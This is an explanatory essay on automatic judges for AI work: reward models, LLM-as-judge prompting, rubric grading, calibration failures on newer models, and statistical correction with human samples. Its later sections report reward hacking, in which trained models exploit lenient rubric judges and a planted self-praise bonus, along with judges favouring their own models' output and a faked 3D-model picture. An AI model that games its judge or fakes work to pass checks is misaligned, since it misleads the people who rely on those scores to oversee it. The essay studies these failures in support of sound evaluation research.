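In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, an AI fact-checker matched the labels of careful human raters more often than ordinary workers did. But checking facts is a narrow job, and replacing the people who judge waterfalls, legal briefs and slide decks requires a more general automatic judge, a model trained or prompted to give the verdict a human judge would give. Researchers mainly build such judges by fitting a model to people's comparisons, prompting a language model for a verdict, or having a model grade the work against criteria that experts wrote.

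### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model learns from pairwise comparisons like the ones BASALT collected. The developer takes a neural network, often a language model, and changes its last layer so that it gives a single number to each piece of work. She then assumes that every piece i has a hidden quality R_i and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write it as

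$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)/\beta}}$$

This is the formula the BASALT organisers suggested for simulating a judge, except that β now measures noise instead of reliability. A simulation generates choices from known rewards, whereas fitting a reward model infers the rewards from the choices.

Suppose β is 1 and people prefer waterfall A to waterfall B in 80 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 4 to 1, so the best-fitting gap in quality is ln 4, or 1.39. If people also prefer B to C in 60 of 100 comparisons, the gap between B and C is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The model predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two.

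A neural network doesn't keep a separate score for each waterfall. Training adjusts the network so as to minimise

$$-\sum \ln P(\text{the piece people preferred beats the other})$$

over all the comparisons, and the network has to work out the scores from the pixels or the text. It can therefore score work that no person has seen, which is what makes it useful as a judge and also what makes it risky.

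A judge trained on human comparisons needs a lot of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, regardless of model size. The 2022 BASALT round produced 3,049 usable comparisons across four tasks, or about 760 per task. The threshold may well be different for videos, and lower for the more capable models of 2026, but BASALT's number of comparisons looks small for training a judge.

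### Asking a language model

A developer can describe the task to a language model and ask it to judge, instead of collecting comparisons from people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) set out the main forms. The model either sees two answers and picks the better one, with ties allowed, or gives a mark to a single answer. Comparing every pair requires many more judgments as the number of systems being compared grows. Single marks require fewer, but they can miss small differences and are likely to shift more when the judging model changes.

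An automatic judge can give a fractional rating. Narayanan asked a model to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and recorded the probability it gave to each digit. If the model puts 30% on a 3, 50% on a 4 and 20% on a 5, the rating is the weighted average, 3.9.

With this method, a model could judge videos using the English instructions given to BASALT's contestants. The models of 2024 weren't good enough for this. Wybitul and colleagues had three models match videos to descriptions, including 53 Minecraft videos, some of them from BASALT. All three recognised objects well, but only GPT-4o did much better than guessing when the videos differed in the order of the actions, and its performance fell by about half as the number of actions rose to eight. Those models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to how well a model of late 2026 would judge a MakeWaterfall video. Researchers could test one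 on the 3,049 stored comparisons.

### Marking against written criteria

The third method splits quality into separate questions. For each request, someone writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. A language model then decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer meets it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the decisions into a score between 0 and 1:

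$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the model marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. For an invented question about a child's fever, the criteria might be that the answer explains when to see a doctor (weight 5), gives a safe dose of a suitable medicine (weight 3) and recommends aspirin (weight −4, because aspirin can be dangerous for children). An answer that explains when to see a doctor, gives no dose and doesn't mention aspirin scores (5 + 0 + 4)/12, or 0.75.

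Most of the work in building an automatic judge is finding out what criteria experts use. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. Interviewers show senior experts actual AI answers and ask what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small team turns the interviews into written standards and revises them until other experts can apply them consistently. Those experts then label a set of answers, and a senior expert settles disagreements. Finally, engineers adjust the automatic judge until it reproduces the labels. The standards stay fixed while the engineers do this, so nobody can improve the judge's results by redefining what counts as good.

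For AI answers about the news, the judge's F1 scores against the experts' consensus were 0.81 and 0.97 on two measures of source quality and 0.86 on neutrality. A leading model without the standards did much worse on every measure of source quality. Forum AI sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the result.

Like reward models, prompted models and expert-written criteria avoid the formal specification that the BASALT organisers expected any automatic measure to need. A prompted model needs only a description. Experts write their criteria in ordinary language, so nobody has to define "explains when to see a doctor" in code. People supply the standard once, when they build the judge, instead of every time there is something to judge. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of this shift, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that the resulting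 scores are still proxies for what people want.

### GDPval's grader

OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval's 220 public tasks by training a model based on GPT-5 to compare pieces of work as the experts did. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

The five-point gap probably understates how far the grader is from an expert. In a simple model where each expert is right 82% of the time, a grader that agrees with experts 65.7% of the time is right only about 74% of the time, eight points less often than an expert. The model is crude, but agreement between two imperfect judges generally understates the difference between them.

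The average also hides cases where the grader does badly. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and they connect this with evidence that models often favour their own output. This weakness matters because a company would most like to use a grader to compare its own best model with a rival's.

Other failures came from the grader's limited tools. It had no internet access, could run only Python, lacked some fonts and handled sounds other than speech poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons, including three software tasks that needed other programming languages. Better tools would fix most of these problems. OpenAI offers the grader to researchers who can't afford experts, but does not consider it a full substitute for them.

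Automatic judging of these tasks has become routine anyway. The testing company Artificial Analysis, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, runs models on the same 220 tasks, has a panel of automatic judges compare the results in pairs, and turns the verdicts into Elo ratings. It fixes one model's rating at 1,600 so that the scale doesn't drift as it adds new models.

### A judge meets newer models

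The Center for AI Safety had a strong reason to want an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index, because human judging was getting more expensive as models improved. In 2026 it built an agent that opens the AI's work and the freelancer's in real applications, inspects both as a client would, and decides whether the client would accept the AI's work. It calibrated the agent on four earlier models by adjusting one threshold until the agent's overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. It then tried the agent on two newer models.

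| Work by | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models (used for calibration) | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At these rates, people accepted GPT-5.5's work on 15 of the 240 projects, and the automatic judge accepted it on 43. Moving the threshold within a reasonable range made little difference.

The match on the earlier models is no evidence that the judge was accurate, because someone can set a threshold so that a judge accepts 3.3% of the work even if it accepts the wrong 3.3%. The newer models were the first real test, and the judge failed to measure how much work they could do. It was much better at ranking the models. Its rank correlation with the human results was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match, and it placed both new models well above the others. But it put GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 less than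 one percentage point apart, whereas the human acceptance rates were much lower and about two points apart.

The Center explains that judging this work properly is itself a demanding computer task. The judge has to open a 3D project in professional software and use the software competently, which agents still do poorly. An automatic judge is therefore likely to miss the same faults that an AI worker couldn't detect in its own work. It may also miss fakes like GPT-5.5's picture of a 3D model.

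Another cause may be that the newer work had already passed a similar automatic judge. For its newer tests, the Center added a second agent that reviews each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises until the reviewer accepts the work or the money runs out. If the reviewing agent and the calibrated judge miss the same faults, the faults left after revision would be ones the calibrated judge can't detect. The Center didn't test this, and the newer models may simply produce more convincing failures.

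If the explanation about computer use is right, automatic judges should improve as agents learn to use professional software. But the agents they judge will improve at the same time, and nothing guarantees that the judges will remain more capable.

### Agreement with whom, and about what?

Narayanan's study of the SummEval summaries shows that a single figure for agreement with people can mean little. One automatic judge's ratings of 1,600 summaries had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. A developer could truthfully report that the judge was fairly good or that it was useless, depending on which group they compared it with.

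Larger judges agreed more with the experts, but none agreed much with the crowd workers. Narayanan tested six versions of one model as the judge, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.053. The largest judge was still well short of a single expert, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with those of the other two. The models are from an older generation, so newer ones might get closer to the experts, but no judge can closely match both groups when their ratings are unrelated.

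Agreement among automatic judges is even weaker evidence. *Agreement Without Alignment*, published in October 2026, reports that clarifying the marking criteria without consulting human labels increased automatic judges' agreement with one another but not their agreement with people.

In some studies, automatic judges match people as well as people match one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used automatic judges to assess AI attempts to find scientific laws, and checked the judges against labels from five experts.

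| Question | Kappa, automatic judge and experts | Kappa, pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure (five levels) | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

The judge was within the human range on all three questions, though on validity it was only as good as the least consistent pair of experts. On the five-level question, it chose the experts' exact level only two-thirds of the time, but it was more than one level off in just two of 135 cases. These are fairly narrow questions about a written answer, and the judge didn't have to operate any software or decide whether something was beautiful.

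A claim that an automatic judge is as good as people can also depend on how the study treats ties. *ReFigBench* (2026), a test in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, reports that its automatic judge matched clear human preferences 72.4% of the time, more often than two people agreed with each other. But 30% of the human verdicts were not clear preferences. When the study counted ties as a third verdict, agreement fell to about 52%, with a kappa of at most 0.28. The judge could usually pick the figure that people clearly preferred but was poor at recognising when they had no clear preference.

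### What happens under optimisation?

None of these checks used work from a model trained to score well with the judge being tested, except possibly the work from the Center's newer models. An automatic judge's score, like any other, can be fit for measuring but not for training. A developer can optimise against a judge by having a model write n answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest (best-of-n sampling), or by using the judge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that the quality it stood for stops improving or falls.

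In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a language model is optimised against an automatic judge. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and had the gold model score the results. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

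For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of 2.4, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives 3.2. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β (unrelated to the noise in the Bradley–Terry model) is how quickly the small model's errors reduce that rate. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at d = α/β the whole gain is lost. Gao and colleagues worked out the form of the curve from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores.

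The gold score falls because optimisation must be finding answers that the small model systematically overrates. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, an answer that scored two points above average would, on average, be one point better by the gold score. Under ordinary assumptions about the noise, a higher score would therefore still mean a better answer on average.

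More human comparisons help, but very slowly. Aouad and colleagues extended the 2022 work, with a larger model again playing the part of people, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K isn't the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the gain by only about 41%. At the price BASALT paid in 2022, that would mean spending $487 million instead of $49,000. The formula also gives a practical rule, which is to let the model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows.

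Both studies used a model in place of people, so they show how one model diverges from another. Real people might diverge from a reward model sooner, since they notice things that no model of the same family would.

NotYourRL's reward model predicted more than 80% of the preferences the team had generated with rules, but it did not improve the agent. The team left it out of its final entry and submitted an agent trained by imitation alone. This result is weaker evidence because the model never learned from people's judgments.

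### Answers that meet every criterion

Written criteria might be safer, because each one is a specific question that leaves a judge less room to be swayed by superficial appeal. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, with another model marking its answers against criteria. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which took no part in the training, marked the same answers against the same criteria.

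GPT-4o-mini, which did the marking, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria before training began. Of the criteria it newly counted as met during training, all three panel members rejected 39% early on and 65% by the end. By then, GPT-4o-mini's score had risen sharply while the panel's had levelled off. GPT-4o-mini typically gave credit for half of a two-part criterion, for a claim the answer only implied, or for something on roughly the right topic.

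A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, prevented most of this. It had agreed with the panel on 92.1% of the medical criteria, and with it as the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't rise.

But the better judge didn't make the answers better overall. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete, but almost three points less concise and about one point worse on both relevance and factual correctness.

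Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the criteria are at fault. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted material. Hardly anyone can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble, even experts who can list what a good one should include. BASALT's organisers had the same problem with "don't harm the village", and writing these criteria in English didn't remove it.

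The study shows only a correlation between longer answers and incomplete criteria. Each result comes from a single training run, and the verdicts made without criteria came from models instead of people. The criteria also came from an automatically generated collection. In HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, 76% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something, so expert authors seem to reduce the imbalance without removing it.

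Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a flaw in a judge, which let them observe the process more directly. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and tracked the original score separately. In six of eight set-ups, the model found the bonus after between 68 and 478 training steps, and the score with the bonus kept climbing while the original score stalled or fell. The model found the bonus sooner when the irrelevant feature tended to appear in good answers anyway. In the other two set-ups it never did, probably because it almost never produced the feature by chance. A flaw in a judge is therefore dangerous only if the model finds it during training, though longer training makes that more likely.

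### Correcting a judge with a human sample

A researcher who only wants to measure can use a biased judge safely if people check a sample of its verdicts. Suppose an automatic judge passes 60% of 1,000 outputs. The researcher draws 100 of them at random and has people judge those. The automatic judge passes 58 of the 100, and people pass 41. The judge is therefore too generous by about 17 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is

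$$60\% + (41\% - 58\%) = 43\%$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends it as an alternative to building better judges, because the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is.

The uncertainty depends on how consistent the judge's errors are. Suppose the 100 double-checked outputs divide like this.

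| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge passes | 38 | 20 | 58 |
| Automatic judge fails | 3 | 39 | 42 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The correction is the average of 100 differences, of which 20 are −1, three are +1 and 77 are 0. Their variance is 0.23 − 0.17², or 0.201, so the standard error is √(0.201/100), about 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 52%. If the researcher had used only the human verdicts, she would have estimated 41% with a standard error of 4.9 points. In this example, the automatic judge's 1,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 20 more human verdicts would.

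If the judge had passed 17 bad outputs and never failed a good one, the standard error would have been 3.8 points, and its verdicts would have been worth about 70 human ones. If it had passed 30 bad outputs and failed 13 good ones, the standard error would have been 6.3 points, and the simple correction would have been worse than ignoring the judge, unless the researcher gave the judge's verdicts less weight. Having the judge score more outputs doesn't help much in any of these cases, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 human verdicts.

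The 100 outputs have to be chosen at random because the correction assumes that the judge errs as often on the other 900 as on these. If the researcher picks the outputs that are quickest to check, she may choose cases where the judge and people agree, find no bias and report 60%. If she picks the ones that look suspicious, she will overcorrect. She may check some kinds of output more often than others, as long as she picks at random within each kind and weights the results to account for the uneven sampling.

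There is also an older correction, which estimates how often the judge passes good work and how often it fails bad work, and works backwards from those rates. Here the judge passes 38 of 41 good outputs (92.7%) and fails 39 of 59 bad ones (66.1%), which gives

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.661 - 1}{0.927 + 0.661 - 1} = 0.44$$

The two methods give nearly the same answer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows when prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two.

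Correcting an automatic judge's results with human labels matters most when the judge's bias affects two systems differently. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves an application. The judge gives longer answers higher scores and the new mode makes answers shorter, so the student sees no measurable effect. She then labels 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version they came from, and correcting the results with her labels shows that the mode helps.

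None of this fixes a judge that supplies the reward, because training depends on the scores of individual outputs. The correction improves the estimate of the average score but leaves each individual score as wrong as before.

### Is the original argument obsolete?

Shah argued in 2021 that a program can't evaluate tasks like MakeWaterfall, since any program that could do so could serve as the missing reward function. One response is that this argument is obsolete, because programs now score open-ended work that nobody can define in code, and on some questions they agree with experts as well as experts agree with one another. Human judges also make mistakes, often in the same direction, so it is unfair to require an automatic judge to be perfect before it replaces them.

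That response is right that the premise no longer holds, because automatic judges can now score such tasks. But the link Shah drew between scores and rewards has held up very well. Developers began training on automatic judges almost as soon as they had them, and the experiments above show how the scores then diverged from quality.

The evidence better supports the other response, that people are still the standard but now check the judge instead of every piece of work. The case for trusting the judge of scientific laws is based on labels from five experts, and the Center for AI Safety learned that its judge rated work too highly only because people had judged the same projects. Without the human results, it would have reported that GPT-5.5 could do 18% of the freelance work instead of 6%.

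On factual questions where an automatic judge already beats ordinary raters, the judge has to be checked against more careful experts or against later outcomes, which someone still has to collect.

The judge that measures a system should play no part in training it or selecting its outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues improved GPT-5's results on GDPval partly by having it produce four attempts and letting a GPT-5 judge choose among them. OpenAI's automatic grader is also based on GPT-5, so it would have been a poor way to measure the improvement. The researchers used human preferences, and found that the selection step and better instructions together produced a gain of five percentage points.

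A separate automatic judge helps, but may share the first one's weaknesses. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for praising itself, its score on a test of following instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But its score on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5, so someone who relied on that judge would have missed the damage.

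People also need to repeat the check for each new generation of models and whenever the judging model changes. This can be hard to arrange. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate AI advice on executives' decisions, describes human evaluation as the best method for open-ended tasks, but reports that adding newer models becomes infeasible as the organisation loses access to the original experts.

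The repeated check can be much smaller than a full evaluation. For the Remote Labor Index, people could review all the work that the automatic judge accepts and a random sample of what it rejects. The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects. Having three people review each of those 43 would take about 25 hours at the 2025 pace, compared with 137 hours for all 240. Reviewing a random 50 of the 197 rejections would take about another 28 hours. If people accepted even one of those 50, it would represent about four projects, which is a large error when the human total is 15. The sample would therefore have to be larger if the judge turned out to reject good work.
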